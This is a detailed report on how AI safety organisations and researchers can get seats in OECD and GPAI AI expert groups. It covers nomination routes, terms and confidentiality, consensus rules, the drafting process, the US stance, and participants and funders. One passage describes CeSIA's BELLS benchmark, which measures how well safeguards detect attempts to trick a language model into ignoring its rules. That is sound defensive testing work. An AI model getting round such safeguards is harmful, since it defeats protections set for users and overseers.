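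The co-chairs or the Secretariat can also invite someone whom nobody has nominated. They may do so to bring in specialised expertise, make a group more diverse or address "other relevant concerns", a category that could include almost any reason. The co-chairs must approve experts the Secretariat finds this way. But the Secretariat nominates the co-chairs and selects them after consulting member countries and experts, so it has a good deal of influence over who joins.

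Individual experts have to meet few criteria. They should know about AI policy and related issues, and be able to use the group's online tools, mainly Microsoft Teams and Office. The terms include no requirement for a degree, publication record or minimum seniority. Most of the criteria concern the group as a whole, which should have a balance of disciplines, sectors, genders and regions. A strong candidate can therefore lose out if the group already has several similar members.

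### Members and observers

Experts join a group as either members or observers. According to the OECD's terms, there is in practice "no substantive difference" between the two, except that members may get priority when space or logistics limit an in-person meeting. Observers have the same one-year term and the same duties, and the OECD expects them to speak up in discussions.

Since the groups meet mainly by video, the exception will rarely matter. It could matter in Paris, where the Secretariat tries to hold in-person meetings alongside those of the Digital Policy Committee (DPC) or its AI working party, AIGO. An observer who cannot get a place there also misses the chance to talk informally with government delegates. Even so, a non-profit offered an observer's seat has little reason to turn it down in the hope of getting a member's seat.

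### How long a seat lasts

A seat lasts one year, and experts can renew it any number of times. The Secretariat records who attends each meeting. Towards the end of the year it asks experts whether they want to continue, and the co-chairs then consider each person's interest, attendance and contributions. Delegations can recommend that their nominees stay, or nominate someone else. The Secretariat may tell delegations how often their nominees attended.

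An expert can also lose a seat if the group moves on to a subject that needs other skills. Some experts no longer have seats. For example, one expert from Partnership on AI was in the groups on risk and on incidents, and the OECD now labels their profile "Former ONE AI participant".

The OECD appoints individuals rather than their employers, but a seat usually depends on the person's job. Experts who change jobs must tell the Secretariat and their nominator, who then decide whether to keep or replace them. A researcher who leaves a non-profit for an AI company might therefore lose the seat, but the non-profit has no right to fill it. If CSISAC had nominated the researcher, it could offer the seat to a privacy group.

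### What experts owe the OECD

Experts are supposed to use their own judgement, whatever the interests of "the entity to which an individual might owe their appointment". A researcher nominated by a ministry is therefore free to disagree with it, though this freedom is not fully secure because the ministry can propose somebody else at the end of the year. The OECD also expects experts to attend all meetings if possible, work towards consensus and treat each other with respect, including on social media.

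The OECD does not pay experts or cover their travel, though experts can ask for an exception. This suits companies and governments, which can treat the work as part of an employee's job, but a small non-profit has to fund it from a grant.

Under the confidentiality terms, experts may not release material from their group "to any person" unless its source has specifically authorised them to. Read literally, this includes colleagues. A policy researcher who receives a draft with a technical passage about testing AI models would need permission to show it to a colleague, even one better able to check it. Experts should also not use the group's documents or discussions for any purpose outside its work.

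The expert group on AI futures started with a looser rule than the 2024 terms. Under the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), its meetings normally followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear as long as they do not reveal who said it. An expert could therefore use a point from a meeting in a public report without permission. The 2024 terms require permission, and it is safer to follow them.

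These limits affect campaign groups more than research institutes. If a draft omits severe risks from advanced AI, an expert can object within the group, but cannot leak the draft or start a public campaign that quotes it. The expert's organisation can still publish its general views, but would have to be careful about criticising an unpublished text that it knows only through its expert.

Experts must also avoid conflicts of interest, real or apparent, and tell the Secretariat and co-chairs at once if one arises. They can then withdraw from the discussion or appoint a temporary replacement. The OECD does not define a conflict, so it is unclear whether a grant from an AI developer would count. The conflict would be more obvious if an expert worked for a non-profit that charges for testing AI models while helping the group decide whether to recommend outside testing. Strong opinions about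 AI risk are not in themselves a conflict, since the groups exist to collect expert opinions.

Experts may not speak for the OECD or its Secretariat, but the OECD wants them to be "ambassadors" for their groups and to promote the work at events and on social media. An AI safety organisation can therefore promote a published report that its researcher contributed to, but should not present the researcher's own opinions as the OECD's.

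The terms list no penalties for breaking these rules. The obvious sanction is to let a seat lapse at the end of the year.

### Two places in 84

Under the OECD's terms, each of the 38 member countries can nominate up to two experts per group as members, and each of the four stakeholder bodies can appoint up to two. That allows 84 members, 76 from countries and eight from stakeholder bodies. Civil society, through CSISAC, has two of these places, or about 2.4%. The total excludes experts from the Commission, partner countries and international organisations, and anyone the co-chairs invite.

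AI safety organisations have no share of their own and would have to compete for CSISAC's two places.

The figure may make civil society look weaker than it is. The 84 places are a maximum, since a country can nominate one expert or none. CSISAC can propose more than two people, but any beyond the first two join as observers. Observers can say as much as members, so the quota affects people's titles more than how much they can contribute. Governments can also nominate researchers from non-profits, and the co-chairs can invite as many as they like.

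Serving in an expert group takes more time than money. The OECD estimates that members need at least about 2.5 hours a month, or 30 hours a year. This allows for a 90-minute meeting every month and another hour for preparatory calls with the co-chairs. Groups meet for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, however, so meetings take only 10 to 13 hours a year. The estimate does not separately count time spent reading drafts. In the futures group, for instance, the OECD warned experts that it might ask them to review reports and fill in questionnaires, though it promised to keep the burden small.

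Co-chairs spend 3 to 5 hours a month helping to prepare meetings. They also moderate the meetings and keep track of the group's outputs, and they may present its work to AIGO and the DPC. They help decide what the group works on and who joins it. Under the terms, co-chairs should be balanced across government, business and civil society, so a civil society expert has a realistic chance of becoming one.

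This is a small commitment for a non-profit with ten staff. If a full-time employee works about 1,650 hours a year, an ordinary seat takes roughly 2% of one person's time, and co-chairing takes at most 4%. Travel would add the most, since a single two-day trip to Paris would add 16 hours to the 30 hours, plus the fare and a hotel. The work may also come at a bad time, because the organisation does not choose when drafts arrive.

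### A ten-person non-profit looks for a seat

Suppose a non-profit in Brussels has ten employees, one of whom tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks. It wants a seat for her in the group on AI risk and accountability.

The non-profit could start with the Belgian government, which has two member places in the group. It would have to find the official who represents Belgium in AIGO and persuade them to nominate her. The OECD notes on its AIGO page that governments often send the officials who run their national AI strategies, so both places may already be taken. Belgium might still be able to nominate her as an additional observer, which the terms allow "in some cases". The main advantage of this route is that she would get to know an official who sits in AIGO, where governments discuss the group's work. However, it depends entirely on one or two people in a ministry, who may move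 to another job.

The European Commission is also in Brussels and can nominate experts, but the terms do not give it a fixed number of places. It is likely to prefer its own staff. In 2023, for example, its head of sector for AI policy, Irina Orssich, co-chaired the incidents group. The Commission is worth approaching if the researcher already advises it, but otherwise a nomination is unlikely.

The non-profit could join CSISAC instead, but it would then need the other members' support for one of the two member places or an observer place. This could easily take more than a year. ITAC might suit her technical work better, if the non-profit could meet ITAC's condition about the open internet. The effort makes sense mainly for an organisation that also wants the other benefits of membership.

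A direct invitation is probably the quickest way in, since the non-profit would not have to join anything or persuade a ministry. It would have to convince the Secretariat and the co-chairs that its expert has knowledge the group lacks. The terms describe no application form, so the first step would be an email briefly explaining her work and the gap it would fill. Experts already in the group can suggest guest speakers, so it would help if one of them suggested her. A good talk on how to test models for cyberattack skills would show her expertise better than a CV.

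This has worked for the head of at least one small organisation. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, joined the incidents group as an "invited expert" in June 2023, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents* (2023). The OECD had earlier invited her to a group on national AI policies, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller becomes member of OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE.AI)*. The OECD's expert network then had 88 members, most of them nominated by governments and international organisations, and only a "limited number" of invited experts. Organisations that have not worked with the OECD before may find a first invitation harder to get than a later one.

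No delegation has a reason to argue for keeping an invited expert at the end of the year, so she would have to rely on her attendance and on being useful to the co-chairs. The Brussels non-profit should therefore write to the Secretariat first, but also introduce itself to the Belgian delegate, who could nominate her later.

### Which rules apply in 2026

GPAI's concept note, which its Executive Council approved three weeks before the OECD published the ONE AI terms, also covers the appointment of experts. GPAI had its own experts before the merger, and its *Terms of Reference* (2022) let people nominate themselves with a CV and a statement of interest. Neither the concept note nor the ONE AI terms, both from 2024, mentions this option.

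| | GPAI terms, November 2022 | GPAI concept note, June 2024 | ONE AI terms, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose an expert | GPAI members, or the expert | GPAI members | OECD members, the Commission and stakeholder bodies; partner countries if invited |
| Who can invite others directly | Working groups, for single meetings | The Secretariat | The co-chairs or the Secretariat |
| Length of appointment | Three years, renewable | No time limit | One year, renewable |
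| Limit on numbers | Six experts for every GPAI member, in total | None given | Two member places per group for each OECD country and stakeholder body |

The two texts from 2024 conflict less than they appear to in the table. The concept note provides for nominations on a "rolling basis", and the ONE AI terms have no closing date either. A one-year appointment that an expert can renew indefinitely is also compatible with having no time limit, provided the yearly review is about whether the expert is still active and useful.

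The GPAI note and the ONE AI terms differ more on who can nominate experts. The note lets a GPAI member outside the OECD, such as India, nominate experts just as France can, while under the ONE AI terms India would have to wait for an invitation. The note also does not list the stakeholder bodies among those who nominate, so CSISAC and ITAC could not nominate experts if the note were the only text in force.

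The concept note does not seem to have replaced the ONE AI terms. In July 2026 the OECD's page about AIGO still named the four stakeholder bodies as nominators, described a yearly round of renewals and referred readers to the ONE AI terms. The terms were also still available to download from the OECD in March 2026. But the OECD had not dropped the concept note, since *About our work, partnerships and governance* referred readers to it in July 2026 for full details of how GPAI works.

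Both texts are therefore in use, and the OECD has not published guidance on which prevails. The ONE AI terms are later and much more detailed, so they will probably govern expert group seats for anyone applying in late 2026. The concept note has more political weight because it is annexed to the ministers' New Delhi declaration. This would matter mainly to a non-profit in a country like India or Brazil, because the non-profit could cite the note when asking its government for a nomination.

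### National AI institutes and the three centres

Under the concept note, every GPAI member can also designate organisations as "national AI institutes" to take part in the expert community. These may be public research bodies or private non-profits, and they must have "significant research activity" in AI and show that they could contribute to GPAI's mission. The status belongs to the institute, unlike a seat in an expert group, so the institute would keep it if any one employee left.

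Before the merger, GPAI members could use their institutes to give a project expertise and administrative support, if GPAI's Executive Council agreed. Under the 2024 GPAI note, institutes could test and expand projects in their own region. They get no seat of their own in the Plenary or the Steering Group, and their own countries fund them.

The note sets no minimum size, so the ten-person non-profit in Brussels could qualify. But a government choosing an institute to represent its research is more likely to pick a university centre or a national laboratory. Public funding might also be awkward for an organisation that criticises the government's AI policy. For most AI safety organisations, a seat for one researcher is easier to get and brings them closer to the drafting of reports.

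A non-profit that cannot get a seat can still work with one of GPAI's three expert centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. The centres run projects outside the official work programme and say they are "always ready to welcome new contributors", according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. Experts can join project committees, supply examples or try out tools. Judging by the early partnership, this work takes more time than sitting in an expert group. GPAI asked its experts then for 6 to 8 hours a month (72 to 96 a year), according to its *Expert participation*.

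The centres' plan for 2026 has nine projects. The ones the OECD describes include data sharing by governments, AI at work, student exchanges and AI in more languages, but none of them deals mainly with severe risks from advanced AI. A safety organisation could meet useful people there, but taking part would be an indirect way to influence an OECD report, and 72 hours would cover more than two years in an ordinary expert group.

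## How an expert's comment reaches a published text

Suppose the researcher in Brussels gets her seat in the group on AI risk and accountability. She wants an OECD report to recommend that developers test new models for cyberattack skills before releasing them. Her recommendation has to get past the Secretariat, the other experts and GPAI's Steering Group. After that, any GPAI member can stop the report.

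### From the work programme to a published report

A report begins as an item in GPAI's work programme. If the programme contains nothing on testing AI models, the researcher has no draft to comment on. Under GPAI's concept note, a planned report then goes through six steps:

1. The Secretariat writes an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on the outline, which the Secretariat may have revised.
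4. The Secretariat writes the full document in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary comments on the document or, if it is ready, approves and declassifies it.
6. The Secretariat publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos.

The researcher has the most freedom at the start, when she can ask for a section on testing before anyone has to agree on its wording. Nothing obliges the Secretariat's staff to accept one expert's comment, so they can include her suggestion, reword it or leave it out. They have less discretion once the whole group has discussed the suggestion, because the OECD's terms for experts require reports to reflect the group's "deliberations and choices" accurately.

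Some governments first see the outline in the Steering Group. The plan for 2024 gave seats there to 15 countries and the EU, alongside the stakeholder bodies, the three expert centres and the co-chairs of the expert groups. A delegate might ask the Secretariat to cut the section on testing to a paragraph, while CSISAC might ask for the section to cover privacy too. The Secretariat could ignore either request, but ignoring a government would be unwise because it can block the report later. The same applies when the outline reaches the Plenary and the remaining governments comment.

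Arguments over the full draft are more likely to be about verbs. "Developers should test their models" could become "developers may wish to consider testing". The Secretariat might make that change before any government asks for it, to avoid an objection it expects. The researcher can propose stronger wording at this stage, but she is now one of many people commenting on an existing text.

Governments receive the final document three weeks before the Plenary meets. Any government can ask to add, remove or weaken a passage. If it insists, the others will usually accept the change unless they would rather abandon the report. The stakeholder bodies and the expert groups' co-chairs attend as observers, so they can argue for keeping the expert's sentence but cannot prevent its deletion. Ministers in the GPAI Council may later endorse or launch the report, though the six steps don't require it.

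The process is slow because the Plenary is only required to meet twice a year. If it discusses the outline at one meeting, comments on the full draft at the next and approves the report at the third, a year passes between outline and approval. Governments can shorten this by making decisions in writing between meetings. Even so, developers may have replaced the models the researcher had in mind by the time the report is approved, so she has good reason to keep her recommendation general.

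### When the experts disagree

No single expert has a veto. Under the OECD's terms, the co-chairs of an expert group aim for full consensus but can accept "rough consensus", in which a minority disagrees and at least 50% plus one of the participants, including observers, agree. In a group of 54, 28 people in favour can be enough even if the other 26 object.

Read literally, the rules count silence as agreement for full consensus but not for rough consensus. A group has full consensus if nobody speaks against a text in its last meetings or through its official channels. If 20 of the 54 support the recommendation on testing and the other 34 say nothing, the group has full consensus. If one of the 34 then objects, the group loses full consensus and needs eight more supporters to reach rough consensus. In practice, the co-chairs might well count silence as agreement there too.

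If the group cannot reach even rough consensus, the Secretariat can still use the discussion in a report, but it must stay neutral and factual and describe the disagreement. The researcher's comment might then lead to a sentence such as "Some experts favoured compulsory testing, while others thought it premature." This is weaker than a recommendation, but it brings the idea to governments' attention. It is most useful on subjects where experts seldom agree, such as the long-term risks that the AI futures group studies.

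### The longer path to a Recommendation

The Secretariat drafts a Recommendation and experts may advise, but the text then goes to AIGO and on to the DPC. Government delegates in either body can add, soften or remove a sentence. The four stakeholder bodies can comment when they take part. Once the DPC agrees on the text, it proposes the Recommendation to the OECD Council.

A single member's objection can still stop the text in the OECD Council, where ministers take the ambassadors' place once a year. Individual experts have no role at this point. If a government wants to delete the sentence on testing, the researcher can save it only by finding another government willing to argue for keeping it.

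A general phrase in a Recommendation can also give the Secretariat a reason to propose a much more detailed report later. When ministers adopted the revised AI Recommendation in May 2024, they instructed the DPC, through AIGO, to develop "further practical guidance" on carrying it out. The OECD cites that instruction in the foreword to its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

### Why early comments count for more

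Once a comment period has closed, an expert group should not reopen a question unless it agrees to do so in light of new information. A researcher who wanted to add a passage late would therefore need her colleagues' consensus before the group could discuss it. In the Plenary, by contrast, a single government can have a passage removed by refusing to accept it.

Co-chairs are in a much better position, because they help to decide what the group works on. They also judge whether enough people are present to proceed, and they can call on a small informal steering group of other experts for help with planning. Under the concept note, co-chairs sit in the GPAI Steering Group, where they can propose new projects, and they may speak in the Plenary. A co-chair can therefore suggest a report on testing, help to shape its outline and defend it when governments discuss it. (The OECD's shorter description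 of the Steering Group in 2026 lists business, civil society and the three centres but not the co-chairs, so a candidate should ask whether co-chairs still attend.)

An ordinary member can do some of this too. Experts may suggest agenda items to the Secretariat, and if one sends a short paper on how to test for cyberattack skills before the outline exists, it could supply the structure of a whole section. An organisation without a seat has to wait for a public consultation, which an expert group may choose not to hold, and by then the headings are probably fixed.

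The public can rarely trace a published sentence to one comment. The Secretariat records expert meetings, but only its own staff can use the recordings. If it publishes a summary, it names speakers only if they agree. This makes it easy for researchers to imply influence they did not have, and may leave those who did change a report unable to prove it.

### Guidance without a list of harms

In 2026, civil society groups and trade unions lost an argument over an OECD text, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which advises companies on how to find and deal with harm they might cause through AI. The guidance appeared on 19 February 2026 (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). The expert group on AI risk and accountability, which had over 100 members, did the preparatory work. CSISAC, TUAC, BIAC and OECD Watch commented on the text. Two committees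 of governments, the DPC and the Investment Committee, oversaw it through their working parties.

OECD Watch and its union partners spent two years pressing for the strongest possible guidance. They wanted it to list the main harms from AI, with examples, so that companies could not overlook them, but the published version contains no such list. OECD Watch also complained that the guidance does not single out governments as users of AI, or repressive governments as possible misusers. In TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, the unions called the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information".

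The OECD explains in the text that it takes a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen". It tells companies how to look for risks and leaves them to decide which matter most. This is reasonable for a document that took more than two years to produce and that governments cannot easily update. But a short list of examples, marked as incomplete, would have dated slowly and helped companies that do not know where to begin. The unions overstated their case when they accused the OECD of failing to acknowledge labour abuses in the AI supply chain. The introduction mentions harmful labour practices in data enrichment, the human work of preparing data for AI systems.

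Neither OECD Watch nor TUAC blamed a particular government. Delegates may have insisted on the general approach, business may have argued for it, or the Secretariat may have chosen it to get the text through two committees. The case is good evidence that two years of organised effort by recognised stakeholders can fail, but not that a veto caused the failure.

### The American position

The United States belongs to both the OECD and GPAI, so neither can approve a text over its objection. In 2025 its government became openly hostile to international AI governance. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a heading on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan directs federal agencies to "leverage the U.S. position in international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies" to promote the American approach, as quoted in the R Street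 Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the plan named the OECD among these bodies and undermined their consensus-based work on AI.

The administration went further at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He criticised a United Nations dialogue by name but did not mention the OECD or GPAI.

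GPAI's ministers met alongside the same summit. The concept note had envisaged a statement or declaration from each annual meeting of the GPAI Council, and ministers had issued declarations in New Delhi and Belgrade in 2024. This time GPAI published only a summary by the co-chairs, Singapore and Korea, which does not commit the other governments to its wording and gives no reason for the change.

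OECD ministers had a similar difficulty. Their meetings in June 2025 and June 2026 ended with statements from the chair instead of agreed texts. Costa Rica took "sole responsibility" for the first (OECD, *Statement of the Chair of the 2025 MCM*, 2025) and Finland for the second (OECD, *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM*, 2026). A Japanese news report reposted by Todaii News linked the lack of a joint statement in 2025 to the Trump administration's "America First" policy. However, ministers also failed to agree on a statement in 2018, when the chair's final draft "did not meet consensus", according to the British government's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*.

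None of this shows that the United States blocked a particular OECD or GPAI text on AI safety, and some evidence suggests otherwise. The guidance on responsible AI came out in the same month as Kratsios's speech, after passing through committees where American delegates sit. The American think tank Brookings (2026) notes in its report on the summit that the United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration. Brookings took this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance, and everything GPAI publishes is voluntary.

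American pressure is better documented in energy policy. *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities* (Giordano, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States succeeded in removing climate change from the main priorities of the International Energy Agency, an autonomous body within the OECD framework. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had threatened to leave the agency if it kept its focus on climate. A large member can influence what an organisation works on as well as what it publishes. If the United States did the same over AI safety, the researcher's report might never enter the work programme, even without a veto.

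She could still look for wording that American delegates can accept. Kratsios said that people need frameworks that protect the public interest in order to trust AI, and he announced an initiative on secure standards for AI agents. A recommendation to test models for cyberattack capabilities fits that concern with security fairly well, but a call for an international licensing body would have almost no chance of being accepted.

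### The case for consensus

The argument for letting any single government block a text is that governments are more likely to use what they have approved. Officials who have negotiated a report know its contents and can defend it at home. Companies can also cite the approved text in several countries. The OECD promotes its guidance on responsible AI to businesses as an "internationally agreed, government-backed tool".

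The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies offer some support for this argument. According to Business at OECD, TUAC and OECD Watch, 75% of OECD members have introduced some regulation that refers to or draws on the guidelines or the related due diligence guidance. Business and its critics agree on that figure, which makes it more credible. But we can't tell from it how often governments would have used a stronger text that some of them opposed. Governments may also approve mainly what they already intended to do. And unlike an ordinary GPAI report, the guidelines have national offices to promote them.

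OECD Watch's reaction to the AI guidance is perhaps better evidence that a weak document can still be useful if governments back it. Though disappointed with the guidance, OECD Watch advises civil society groups to cite it in complaints and policy work, because the OECD's name strengthens their demands. It also plans to press for strong examples in the online case models that will accompany the text.

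Consensus also protects existing texts. The AI Recommendation predates the change in American policy, and the United States cannot weaken it alone, because the OECD Council would have to agree on the new wording. Some other work can also continue when ministers disagree. In June 2025 they could not agree on a joint statement but still adopted two revised Recommendations, on merger review and on digital technologies and the environment (OECD (2025)). For a safety organisation, a narrow text that officials have settled in advance is therefore a more realistic aim than a paragraph in a ministerial declaration.

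### Projects outside the official programme

If governments will not approve her recommendation, the researcher can try to develop the idea as an expert project under GPAI's affiliated brand, which has its own logo and colours. She would send a proposal to the Secretariat, which informs the member governments and gives them three weeks to comment. The concept note does not provide for a vote or explain what happens if a government objects.

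GPAI does not fund these projects, so the researcher would need to find her own money or interest one of the three expert centres, which have national funding and now run the projects as "GPAI Associated Projects". According to the OECD, the centres' activities include a "lab" for experimental work on responsible and safe AI. The lab could suit a toolkit for testing models, which a government might then try out.

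She could publish the toolkit without negotiating its wording with 46 governments, but it would not have their endorsement. The Plenary can later take up an expert project and approve its results, which would then carry the full GPAI and OECD logos. A tool that two or three ministries already use would be easier to defend in the Plenary than an untested proposal.

Holding an event is simpler still. The Secretariat can organise a GPAI workshop on a subject in the work programme after informing the Steering Group and the Plenary, and it sends the Plenary a summary afterwards. The concept note does not require governments to approve what the speakers say. The researcher could demonstrate a test to the delegates who will later comment on the outline, before they have a draft to defend or oppose.

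## Which AI safety organisations take part, and who sits beside them

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit with a team of seven. He already has the kind of seat that the researcher in Brussels wants. His CV lists him as an "OECD AI Expert" since 2024, while his OECD profile lists him as a "ONE AI Observer". Both are accurate, because observers are experts with the same duties as members. But people may also mention the OECD in a biography because they once wrote for its blog, so it is worth checking how the OECD itself describes them.

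### Seats, former seats and blog posts

The OECD publishes short profiles of people in its AI community and labels many of them. "ONE AI Member" and "ONE AI Observer" mean that the person has a seat in the expert network, and "Former ONE AI participant" means that they used to have one. An "AI Wonk contributor" has written for the OECD's blog, which does not require a seat. The table gives the labels for people at seven organisations.

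| Organisation | Person | Expert group | OECD label | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA | Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | None named | ONE AI Observer; AI Wonk contributor | February 2026 |
| CeSIA | Charles Martinet | None named | AI Wonk contributor | June 2026 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Jess Whittlestone | None named | ONE AI Member | March 2026 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Markus Anderljung | AI Futures | ONE AI Member | Undated |
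| Future of Life Institute | Anthony Aguirre | None named | No label | December 2026 |
| The Future Society | Nicolas Moës | AI Incidents; AI Risk and Accountability (in his biography) | No label | Undated |
| SaferAI | Siméon Campos, Chloé Touzet, Henry Papadatos | None named | No label | Undated |
| Partnership on AI | Rebecca Finlay | AI Futures | ONE AI Member | January 2026 |
| Partnership on AI | Name not given | AI Incidents; AI Risk and Accountability | Former ONE AI participant | Undated |

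By these labels, CeSIA, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI and Partnership on AI each have someone with a seat. Partnership on AI is the loosest fit of the four. The OECD's *Rebecca Finlay* profile describes it as a non-profit with over 100 partners, and it works closely with companies that build AI.

CeSIA's two entries have different labels. Segerie has a seat and also writes for the blog. Martinet, the head of policy, is labelled only as a blogger on the OECD's *Charles Martinet* profile, so he could fairly say that he has published with the OECD, but not that he is one of its appointed experts.

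Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has an even weaker connection to the OECD. His biography lists it with TIME and Le Monde among the outlets that have featured him. The OECD's *Siméon Campos* profile lists one publication, a July 2023 blog post about basic safety requirements. The biography's wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could think the OECD had appointed him to a role.

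Someone whose profile has no label may still have had a seat. The OECD's *Anthony Aguirre* profile has none, but Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attended the first meeting of the expert group on AI futures on 13 July 2023, according to the list of participants in OECD (2023). He may have left since. The biography in the OECD's *Nicolas Moës* profile describes him as an expert in two groups, but it must be at least two years old, because it gives the drafting of the EU's AI Act as his current focus and the EU adopted the Act in 2024. His organisation has stayed involved, though. The Future Society (2026) reports that it helped to run a GPAI and OECD workshop on AI incidents in November 2025.

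Even the clear labels may be out of date. They still refer to ONE AI, although the OECD announced that this network and GPAI's experts were forming a new community. The OECD's *Jade Leung* profile lists her as OpenAI's governance lead at the top but as an adviser to the company further down. The person or the Secretariat could confirm whether a seat is current.

### Who else is in the expert groups

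The OECD does not break down its expert community of over 500 people by type of stakeholder. Its online directory listed 597 people in April 2024, including partners outside the expert network (OECD).

Two attendance lists from the AI futures group allow a more exact count. The group started with 54 experts. Excluding the four OECD staff on each list, 50 people attended the July 2023 meeting and 33 attended the next one, held over two days in September 2023 and described in OECD (2024). The attendees divide by employer as follows.

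| Employer | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 (18%) | 5 (15%) |
| Universities and research institutes | 17 (34%) | 9 (27%) |
| Non-profits, think tanks, foundations and technical associations | 17 (34%) | 14 (42%) |
| Governments and the European Commission | 6 (12%) | 5 (15%) |
| Independent | 1 (2%) | 0 |

Companies were a minority at both meetings, but in July they included some of the largest in the field: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, IBM, Intel and Sony. Only IBM and Intel came back in September. AI safety organisations had three people at the July meeting, from the Future of Life Institute, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and nobody at the September one.

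That count understates how many participants worried about advanced AI. Several, such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, worked at universities, and others came from foundations that fund AI safety work. Civil society participants included Access Now, the AI Now Institute and the World Privacy Forum, which work mainly on rights, privacy and the power of technology companies. In September one expert wanted debates about broad social effects to take priority over "narrower considerations on AI safety". Another replied that promoting safety would help governments gain the ability to regulate.

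Some participants have also worked for both safety organisations and AI companies. Leung, who attended for OpenAI, had earlier been GovAI's head of research and partnerships. Holden Karnofsky attended both meetings for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The OECD's *Holden Karnofsky* profile still lists him as a member of the futures group but now places him at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so a seat held by a safety funder in 2023 is now held by a company employee.

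A breakdown by the OECD's own stakeholder types would also be a poor guide to the number of people who work on AI safety, because the OECD puts safety organisations in different categories. It classes GovAI as "Academia" on its *Markus Anderljung* profile, but CeSIA and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as "Civil society". Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, also counts as academia, according to the OECD's *Sean McGregor* profile.

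Business and civil society are formally equal, with the same quota in each expert group and the same observer role in the Plenary. Neither attendance list includes an official of BIAC or of a trade union. But company employees can take part without going through BIAC, just as safety researchers can take part without going through CSISAC. Seven large technology companies were at the July meeting, while BIAC's quota is two places.

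The groups have also grown. By June 2024 the futures group had more than 65 members, and several complained that it was difficult for everyone to contribute properly (OECD, 2024). If all 65 spoke in a typical 90-minute meeting, each would have 83 seconds. Some members proposed smaller sub-groups on particular subjects, which could be more useful than the full meetings to a non-profit with one seat.

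### Blog posts, tools and round tables

An organisation can reach the OECD without a seat. The most visible route from outside is the OECD's blog, which safety organisations already use. In November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Aguirre and two co-authors argued there that the EU should rethink its definition of general-purpose AI systems. The article's main audience was in Brussels. Segerie has also used the blog to argue for global red lines on AI, together with Stuart Russell, a co-chair of the futures group.

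CeSIA also got its benchmark BELLS into the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. BELLS tests the safeguards around a language model, such as software meant to detect users' attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules, rather than the safety of the model itself. According to CeSIA, every safeguard it tested detected fewer than 34.2% of the attempts in at least one set.

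Because the OECD lists BELLS, an official looking for a way to test safeguards may find it without having heard of CeSIA, though no government has to use it. For a small organisation with a useful tool, getting it listed is probably a better use of time than writing a blog post to argue for something that somebody else would have to build.

Meetings outside the official structure are harder to assess. In its first year, CeSIA held round tables with the OECD, the AI company Mistral, Mozilla and French regulators. It says it presented the risks of AI at the headquarters of many of the participants, and that it "partnered with the OECD" to share information on setting numerical risk thresholds, which developers would use to judge how much risk is too much. CeSIA does not describe what either side contributed, so the partnership could have been anything from a joint project to a few conversations.

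Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, spoke at one of these events, a discussion on international AI safety coordination, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The other speakers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Nicolas Miailhe, who founded AI Safety Connect and had been an invited expert in the 2018 expert group. Sharing a panel with Cormann is useful for introductions, but the staff who draft reports are several levels below him.

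Written consultations are open to everyone, with no nomination required. After the June 2024 meeting, the futures group's co-chairs and the Secretariat asked the public for comments on risk thresholds. The OECD describes such exercises as "a virtual seat at the table" for developers, civil society and worried individuals. The phrase overstates their role, since commenters cannot answer objections or see the next draft. Large companies have more staff to answer consultations, but a three-person organisation can send in a good answer in a week.

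People also move between the OECD and these organisations. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's head of policy, previously spent five years at the OECD researching labour, AI and inequality (European Forum Alpbach's *Chloe Touzet*). She worked in the employment directorate, not the AI team (the OECD's *Chloé Touzet*), but she would still know how the Secretariat prepares a report and whom to ask about one, which can take outsiders years to learn.

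### An AI safety funder pays for work at the OECD

Foundations that support AI safety have also paid for OECD work, though indirectly. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of €720,000 to Longview Philanthropy, a non-profit that advises donors, for a project with the OECD to develop policies that could reduce "existential risks from artificial intelligence" (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). Countries that join GPAI pay €20,000 a year, so the grant equals a year's dues from 36 of them.

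Open Philanthropy's grant went to Longview, not to the OECD. But a Longview adviser, Hamish Hobbs, worked inside the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which runs the AI futures work with the AI team. Longview Philanthropy's *Hamish Hobbs* describes him as "embedded" there and leading a project on how the OECD could help countries manage extreme, long-term risks. Open Philanthropy does not name him in its description of the grant, so the grant may have paid for other people's work as well as his, or instead of it.

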